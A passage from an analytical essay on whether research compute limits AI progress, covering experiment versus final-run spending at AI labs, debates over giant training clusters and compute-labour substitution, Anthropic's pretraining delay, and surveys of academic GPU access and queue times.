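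The size of the experiments can't be worked out from spending either. At $2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for about 140 million of the two-hour, eight-chip tests in the example of the two laboratories, or for about a dozen runs as expensive as GPT-4.5's. The actual mix must have been somewhere between the two, and the disagreement about cheap trials and large runs is largely about where in that range a laboratory should be.

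The shares also measure spending, not computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and machines sit idle between runs. If OpenAI's final runs had reached 35% of peak speed and everything else 15%, the final runs would have accounted for about 20% of the operations, twice their share of the spending.

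While it lasts, a training run can take up a larger share of a company's chips than an annual average shows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If that number grew at a steady rate, it was about 200,000 in mid-2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably training. The run would then have occupied between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips for months, leaving the rest for its other researchers and customers.

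Denain and Wu also wondered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some exploration. A follower can read published papers, hear rumours, train on a leading model's output, or just know that something is possible, like the teams that reproduced Google's large experiments on a few graphics cards. It should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share for final runs is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

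### Researchers and customers share the chips

AI companies can use the same chips to run experiments or serve customers, so a popular product can leave researchers with less compute. Newer figures cover this split between research and customer use better than the split between experiments and final training runs.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
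| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third of it | more than half |

OpenAI's 2024 figure for customer compute probably leaves out what Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, as described in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

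OpenAI's researchers got a smaller share of the company's compute in 2025, but almost certainly more compute in total. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, and chips also became cheaper for research work. Anthropic probably spent more on R&D compute in the first six months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts compute costs for that quarter at 58% of revenue.

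In companies with budgets this large, total compute no longer separates fast iteration from access to a scarce supercomputer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet had grown to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, about 17 times its size two years earlier. A laboratory with a million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. A company can now do many experimental runs at a scale that required the best available supercomputer in 2022.

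But demand from customers is growing too. In an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Emberson and Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. If that continues, companies will have to turn customers away, raise prices or take chips from their researchers.

Companies also ration compute among researchers. In *Turning compute into intelligence*, from the investor's publication Air Street Press, an Anthropic employee says that a doctoral student can pursue a question because it is interesting, while a frontier laboratory weighs the compute an experiment needs against how much it will improve the model. Results from the experiments that pass this test go to the people who decide on the big training runs, who use them to reduce uncertainty before committing the compute. In this account, small experiments serve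 more to prepare for large runs than to replace them. The test could discourage the odd, speculative experiments that advocates of cheap compute value most.

Safety research received 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Park also reports that about 30,000 AI agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. Compute per researcher is hard to define when so many requests for chips come from agents. Because a company can start another thousand agents at any time, even one with a huge number of chips can have a queue for them.

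### Lockwood's case against giant supercomputers

Lockwood (2026) argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that companies no longer need the largest possible machine for their most important runs. He used to work on designing very large training clusters at Microsoft, where he spent a year supporting the training of a massive model. He now works for VAST Data, which sells data-storage systems to operators of such clusters. The article reproduces an eight-minute talk he prepared in 90 minutes, and he describes its picture of the future as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial.

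Lockwood's main evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4. The following February OpenAI released a very large model. Lockwood doesn't name it, but the release date identifies it as GPT-4.5. OpenAI marked it for retirement in April and shut it down in July. A few months before GPT-4.5, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. By Lockwood's account, people greeted the reasoning model as enthusiastically as they had GPT-4, and barely reacted to GPT-4.5. He concludes that making models smarter now matters more than making them bigger.

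Lockwood doesn't know what hardware trained the reasoning model, but he infers from three clues that it was a smaller, older supercomputer. The two models came out so close together that they probably trained on different machines, Microsoft hadn't mentioned a second giant new supercomputer, and OpenAI never made a video about how hard the reasoning model was to train. These clues are weak. Microsoft doesn't have to announce every cluster it builds, and companies have many reasons not to make a video.

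Epoch AI's estimates give his conclusion better support. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train those base models. It estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% efficiency, the middle of that range is about 21 million H100-hours, a ninth of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

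But 21 million GPU-hours is still about 10,000 H100s running for three months. The second laboratory in the opening example, with 1,000 linked chips, would need well over two years for the same run. So Lockwood is comparing a giant machine with a very large one, and the comparison does not support the idea that a frontier laboratory could manage with separate eight-chip machines.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because GPT-4.5 was much larger and lacked the new reasoning training. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how a model of that size would perform with reasoning training. To find out whether greater size still helped, OpenAI would have had to give the same reasoning training to both a large model and a small one. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't do this with GPT-4.5 because it would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

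Cost is a separate part of Lockwood's argument. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. If its profit margins were the same and GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight GPUs, a single copy of GPT-4.5 would have needed about 120 GPUs. Both assumptions are guesses, but the price shows that the model was expensive to run. That is a good reason not to sell such a model but a weaker reason not to train one, because a company can use a giant model privately to write training data for a cheaper model.

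### Finishing a run in days

Lockwood sees one remaining use for giant clusters, which is to finish ordinary runs sooner. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs would take about three days on 100,000. Both use 7.2 million GPU-hours, so the company pays the same for the chips. (This assumes that the run speeds up in exact proportion to the number of chips. Facebook's team lost about 9% in going from eight GPUs to 256.)

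He gives two practical reasons for wanting the shorter run. Engineers have to watch a large run around the clock, and few who have done so for months want to do it again. A run can also start well and then fail beyond recovery because of a fault in the data, the design or the machines. A team that finds this out after hours instead of weeks can redesign the model and try again much sooner.

The argument for short turnaround time also applies to large runs. If a run takes a month on 10,000 GPUs, a company with 100,000 linked GPUs could finish ten of them one after another in that month and learn from each, while ten separate clusters of 10,000 would deliver all ten results at the end. Lockwood's reasoning therefore supports building the giant machine, although he denies in his title that AI needs one.

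His data support part of this. From profiles of a couple of dozen recent production runs, he judges that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days instead of impractically big ones for weeks or months. He describes the clusters as moderately sized too, so the profiles are better evidence of a preference for short runs than of a use for giant machines. He doesn't identify the developers, and the runs he happened to have may not resemble those of the leading laboratories.

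The machines have kept growing. Microsoft's Fairwater design links hundreds of thousands of GPUs for a single training job, and Amazon's Rainier has nearly half a million Amazon chips for training Anthropic's models. Lockwood attributes these projects mostly to sunk cost. Microsoft bought the Wisconsin site for Fairwater in 2023, just after GPT-4 had made scale look like the way to improve AI, and such projects take years to finish.

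Sunk cost doesn't explain why companies place new orders, though it may explain why they finish old projects. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 11-fold in two years. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's filing lists about $800 billion in chip contracts. But a large data centre can run thousands of small experiments or serve millions of customers instead of running large training jobs, so construction alone can't refute Lockwood.

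### Why the largest runs may grow again

The evidence up to mid-2025 largely supports Lockwood. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, which would come to a factor of 56. Meta's much larger Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly outperform its rivals' best models. OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

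Epoch AI attributes this to the economics of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text (pre-training). Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training now gave the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million had before. These figures are rough, and the size of the reduction depends on the test used to measure performance.

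According to Epoch AI, OpenAI couldn't quickly apply the new post-training methods at GPT-4.5's scale to get an even better model. The methods needed a lot of testing, the tests were slower and more expensive on large models, and good training problems took time to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

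If this is right, a shortage of time and compute for experiments limited the size of OpenAI's final run. OpenAI was spending more on R&D compute overall, though, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, despite its smaller final run, probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Because the experiments OpenAI lacked were on large models, this episode is better evidence for the value of research compute than for the value of small machines.

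Epoch AI expected the pause in the growth of training compute to be temporary. While post-training made up only 1% of the total, expanding it added little. By one estimate, post-training could grow tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with pre-training after eight months. Tripling it would then double total training compute, and soon would nearly triple it. Developers would again need larger runs to make progress, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also noted that this might not happen, for reasons such as a shortage of good text or of suitable problems for reinforcement learning.

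Lockwood and Epoch AI both think that a new method beat a bigger run in 2024. Lockwood treats this as a lasting change, while Epoch AI thinks that developers will use up the new method's cheap gains and then scale it up as they did the old one. Epoch AI's account is more convincing because it explains both why growth stopped and why it would resume. But it holds only if no other cheap method turns up first, and laboratories are spending billions of dollars on experiments to find one.

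The most direct evidence for the models of 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's training compute, staffing and internal test results, including results for unreleased models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), their main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

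METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI systems. This counts against the strong claim that the speed of progress follows the size of the largest run. However, the finding concerns only the acceleration, and training compute may well have driven much of the progress Anthropic was already making. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers.

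## Estimates of how much research compute limits progress

How much AI systems can speed up research without more compute depends on how well thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists study this with a production function like the one Hanson asked Moravec for. Its inputs are researchers' labour and research compute, and its output is better methods.

### Replacing compute with thought

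The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that gets the most research for its money will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The usual formula keeps σ constant:

research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

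K is research compute and L is labour, both measured as multiples of today's level. Each has a weight of one half, so they matter equally at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √K × √L. When σ is 0, effort equals the smaller of K and L, so adding researchers without adding compute does not increase effort.

The table assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, and gives it as a multiple of today's.

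| σ | Ten times the researchers, same compute | Unlimited researchers, same compute | Same researchers, a fifth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit | 0.54 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 0.45 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 0.42 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The elasticity, σ, makes a very large difference to how much unlimited labour could achieve, but a much smaller difference to the effect of losing compute, unless σ is close to zero.

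### One set of companies, two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to only 25. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could estimate σ from how much more compute per employee the companies used.

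The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, was 2.58 when research compute was counted in operations. At that value, if the relative price of compute fell tenfold, a company would use 380 times as much of it per researcher. Thought and compute would then be good substitutes, and a large supply of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

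Whitfill and Wu then replaced operations with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it used to train models that year. They multiplied this by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the factor is 1,000. Its value doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays constant. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thought is useless without more frontier-scale experiments.

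Changing the definition can reverse the answer. Suppose wages double, the price of compute falls by 90%, and the largest training run becomes 1,000 times bigger. Suppose also that a company hires ten times as many researchers and uses 1,000 times as much research compute.

If compute is measured in operations, researchers have become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher has risen 100-fold. That rise is more than proportional, so σ is above 1 (log 100 / log 20, or about 1.5). If compute is instead measured in frontier-scale experiments, each one now costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The company can afford the same number of these experiments as before but has ten times as many researchers, so the number per researcher has fallen tenfold. That fall is less than proportional to the price rise, so σ is below 1 (log 10 / log 50, or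 about 0.6).

Counting operations assumes that an experiment of a given size stays equally useful as the largest models grow, which is an optimistic version of the case for small runs. Counting frontier-scale experiments assumes that useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest models, as advocates of large runs believe. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which assumption is right, because calculating σ requires choosing one of them first.

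### The constant third

The four companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Epoch AI's later reading of what seem to be the same figures implies that OpenAI's research compute was about nine times its final-run compute, not a third of it. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the estimates of σ wouldn't change, but they would if the ratio changed over time, which it probably did. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose while the final training run for its flagship model shrank.

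In the made-up example, suppose that research compute grew only 100-fold while the largest run still grew 1,000-fold. Both answers then reverse.

| What counts as the input | σ if research compute grows 1,000-fold | σ if it grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Frontier-scale experiments | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, once as the basis for research compute and once as the size of a frontier run. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but largely because of this assumption.

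They also repeated the estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, operations | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But with different compute prices, the first estimate falls slightly below 1, which would make thought and compute weak complements. The second estimate is more stable, though most of its versions rely on the same assumption about research compute.

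Both researchers later joined a larger group to review the evidence. The resulting paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), calls the earlier findings inconclusive and proposes better tests. A company could randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets, then compare their progress. It could save money by using AI agents as the labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

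### A fifth of the compute

Some AI forecasters estimate that a laboratory with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. They assume that the pace of progress is proportional to compute raised to a power of about 0.5, as in the formula with σ equal to 1, so a fifth of the compute divides the pace by 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Researchers' answers collected for the scenario *AI 2027* imply an exponent of 0.43, which divides the pace by 2.0.

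By the same reasoning, the slowdown would be larger if AI systems did all the research, because the company would then run both its researchers and its experiments on chips. With a fifth of the chips, it would have a fifth as many AI researchers working in parallel. Parallel researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so losing four fifths of them would slow research less than running each one at a fifth of its speed. If the loss of researchers raises the exponent by 0.25, to 0.75, the pace of research falls by a factor of 5^0.75, or about 3.3.

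Spending offers another way to estimate the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget as well as it can, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. If research compute made up the rest, its exponent would be about 0.67, and a fivefold cut in that compute would slow progress by a factor of 2.9.

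The estimates for human researchers range from about 2 to 3. They are informed guesses, since none comes from observing a laboratory that lost most of its chips. The exponent may also hold only for modest changes. A laboratory that loses a little compute can drop its least promising experiments, but one that loses four fifths may have to stop running experiments of a certain size altogether.

### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

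A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without needing more chips. Tom Davidson examines the main objection to it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Sceptics argue that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. Careful planning can save some compute, they say, but progress eventually slows because the easy ideas run out and each new one takes more experiments to find.

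The economic version of the objection uses estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, from other industries. One study of American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7. If that value held for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Davidson reports that estimates across the economy range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times.

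He gives several reasons to distrust the comparison:

- The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because companies reorganise to use whatever they have most of. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise in days.
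- Researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips.
- Progress may have several routes, such as better experimental design or better tools built around existing models. A shortage of compute would have to block all of them.

The first two reasons are strong, but they mainly show that factory data can't settle the question. The fourth reason again depends on experiment size. More efficient algorithms let a laboratory repeat last year's experiments with less compute. But if the laboratory also uses those algorithms to train a much better model, experiments near the new frontier still take the same share of its chips.

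Davidson also finds the implied speed limits implausible, and thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold. This claim is an intuition about the question in dispute, and he grants that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

A commenter on the post argued that compute for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million since AlexNet, while labour for leading AI research has grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the two were strong complements, the shortage of labour should by now have made extra compute almost worthless, yet companies keep buying more. Davidson found this convincing against the version that counts raw compute, but weaker against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because the number of those a laboratory can run has grown far less.

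He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could slow the later stages a great deal. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone will produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

### Models with and without experiments

Later models differ most in what they assume about experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. In the long run, their model gives

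growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ reflects how much extra compute speeds up discovery and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The model uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. It predicts that AI systems will complete month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. If the systems must succeed 80% of the time, the predicted delay is seven years.

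As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon grew with training compute at a similar rate in both, as their model predicts. But this comparison tests only the benefit of a larger training run. They assume that experiments alone set the pace of discovery, and this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

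Cunningham and colleagues take a more neutral approach. They ask how much each gain in AI capability must add to research effort for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and reason as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort supports about one doubling of efficiency.
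2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, which takes about 15% per point.

Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen by about 16 points. That is a gain of 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by less than 50% rather than doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, but they also expect the gain per point to grow as models improve.

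Experimental compute could push the gain per point back down. If it complements labour strongly, each further improvement in AI researchers will add less, because they will be waiting for experiments. Training compute could cause a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which methods help only up to the amount of training compute available. If a company has 100 units of training compute, raising the quality of its methods from 100 to 1,000 gains nothing until it has enough compute for a larger run.

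Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Under this model, acceleration can sustain itself only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and each chip does more automated research as software improves. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the published ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws.

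Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. Compute in his model only runs AI researchers, and he expressly leaves out the possibility that a lack of compute for experiments slows them down. Including it would probably lower the 49%. His elasticity of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83) describes how well one research task can replace another and comes from a general model of AI's effect on the economy.

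At AI companies, AI systems that do research compete for chips with the experiments they propose. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless total compute grows fast enough, using more chips to run AI researchers leaves fewer for experiments.

### The amount of compute and access to it

Most of these estimates concern the amount of compute, not how quickly or how widely researchers can use it. The two laboratories in the opening example have very different waiting times, but a formula that counts operations gives them the same research compute. Even the count of frontier-scale experiments is just one total divided by another, so for the first laboratory it would include large experiments that its separate machines can't run.

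A laboratory therefore can't determine from an exponent of 0.5 whether to shorten its queue or buy more chips. Past data may mix the two effects, since a company that buys more chips often also shortens its queues. The randomized trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would have the same limitation unless they also varied the waiting time while keeping total compute fixed.

In his replies to comments, Davidson considers the possibility that researchers have to run important experiments one after another and can't shorten them beyond a certain point, which would limit the speed of progress even with extra chips. He doubts that the limit is severe, because a severe limit would imply that expanding research eventually stops being worthwhile, which he says has never happened in other sciences. But he accepts that the limit will apply to some extent, and that the historical argument about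 compute and labour doesn't address it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without stopping other research. Its chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

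The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The main assumption is that R&D continues during the delay. Researchers can keep testing ideas with existing models and smaller runs, and the large run can begin in January using what they have found. The company would then lose some time with the new model but little of the research for later ones.

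The same group's forecasts for waiting periods help explain the small number. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout a rapid acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait for every new model thus has a larger effect than a single delay three times as long, because it slows the feedback loop each time.

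Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecast can both be right, since a company can fall behind its rivals without much changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

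If progress depended almost entirely on completing the largest run quickly, as Sutskever's email implied, a six-week delay should set progress back by close to six weeks. The forecast of two to three days comes from a model in which research continues to advance without that run, so it isn't independent evidence that research would do so. The outcome at Anthropic won't provide a clean test either, because the company is also cutting the labour behind its capabilities research. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to alignment projects.

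## Surveys, publication records and public computing programmes

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States, and most preferred extra staff to extra compute. The survey question was similar to the one that Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers.

### The CSET survey

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey. The contact list had about 27,000 authors who published at leading AI conferences and journals between 2016 and 2021, plus about 3,900 people in industry. Between late spring and July 2022, the survey received 410 complete and 123 partial replies, less than 2% of the list, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

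About half of respondents (52%) said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers if the budget of their latest project had doubled. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. When they rated what had mattered to their most significant recent project, 90% called specialised skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute.

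But 76% of respondents had revised projects at least "sometimes" in the previous two years because they lacked compute. Fewer had turned a project down for that reason, and 43% had never done so. A shortage of compute therefore seems to change projects more often than it prevents them, which fits the earlier prediction that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments. Lack of data caused more revisions than lack of compute, and respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of compute.

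In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita explain that academics worried less than expected about compute because those without much of it had already moved into subfields and projects that need little. One survey respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." A lack of compute may therefore have had its main effect years earlier, when people chose what to work on. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough.

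CSET's survey is now mostly of historical interest, because it ended a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its academic and industry respondents had used similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding projects. But by 2024 industry was producing nearly 90% of notable AI models, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers about foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) rose from 2% of the papers accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

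### Four GPUs for a few days

Later surveys asked about hardware in more detail. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), by Ji-Ung Lee and colleagues, 229 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) said how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen of them had 85.6% of the total, or about 640 GPUs each, while 88% had about five each. Researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments, so a GPU count is a poor guide to whether people feel held back.

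*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their access at 3 out of 5 or lower. Several complained about waiting, and one said it could take two or three days to get GPUs. Forty-one percent said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines, which limits the largest possible run however long they wait. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through Twitter and Slack, so it may overrepresent people with complaints.

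Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to train well-known models on such hardware. They timed a few training steps with each combination of software settings and extrapolated from the fastest. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of openly documented language models.

| Parameters | Four RTX 3090s (consumer cards) | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
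| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

Sutskever associated breakthroughs with models that train in 7 to 10 days. On four A100s, such a model would have between 160 and 410 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the NanoGPT speedrun. Training time also depends heavily on software. With default settings, the billion-parameter model would take 41 days on four A100s instead of 18.

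Cloud computing would let academics avoid the queue, but 85% of the respondents had no budget for it. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at less than $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. If Amazon charged the same rate by the hour, renting would be cheaper only for a group that needed the machine less than about 31% of the time. The purchase price leaves out electricity and staff, so the real threshold is somewhat higher. A university that wants the most computation for its money will therefore buy machines and keep them busy, which means its researchers will have to wait to use them.

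### Records from a university cluster

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured job waits on a university cluster with 319 GPUs over ten days in autumn 2024, during which 150 people submitted 7,399 jobs. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. About a quarter of jobs ran for less than ten minutes, so a two-hour wait would make up more than 90% of their turnaround time.

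People waited for GPUs even though, on average, only 29% of the cluster's GPU processing capacity was in use. Half of the jobs used less than 5% of the capacity they had reserved. The cluster gave each job whole GPUs, so no other job could use the spare capacity. Three quarters of the single-GPU jobs averaged less than 20% of the GPU's processing capacity and never needed more than 20% of its memory, so several of them could probably have shared one GPU. By allowing this, the university might have shortened its queue considerably without buying more hardware.

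Users also made scheduling harder by requesting inaccurate run times, which makes rules that let short jobs go first work badly. Only about 20% of jobs ran for within a factor of two of the time requested, and a third hit their time limit, at which point the scheduler normally stops them.

Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that the long wait for several GPUs is one reason why 95% of jobs were for only one. That would support premise 4 of the argument for fast iteration, that waiting makes researchers less bold. But many users may have needed only one. Chemists and chemical engineers accounted for about 61% of the reserved GPU time and computer scientists for 5%, so the cluster is better evidence about how universities share machines than about AI research.

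In a contest to predict who would have a child, teams that needed GPUs had to request time on a secure computing system five days ahead. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports that such constraints affected the teams' choice of methods and contributed to one of the three GPU teams failing to produce a valid entry.

Queues may matter more as AI agents do more of the work. In the ten-week project that Safdar and Saadeldin ran on a shared cluster, the agent changed its code in less than a minute and interpreted results in seconds. Waiting in the queue was often the longest part of the cycle.

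### GPUs and citations

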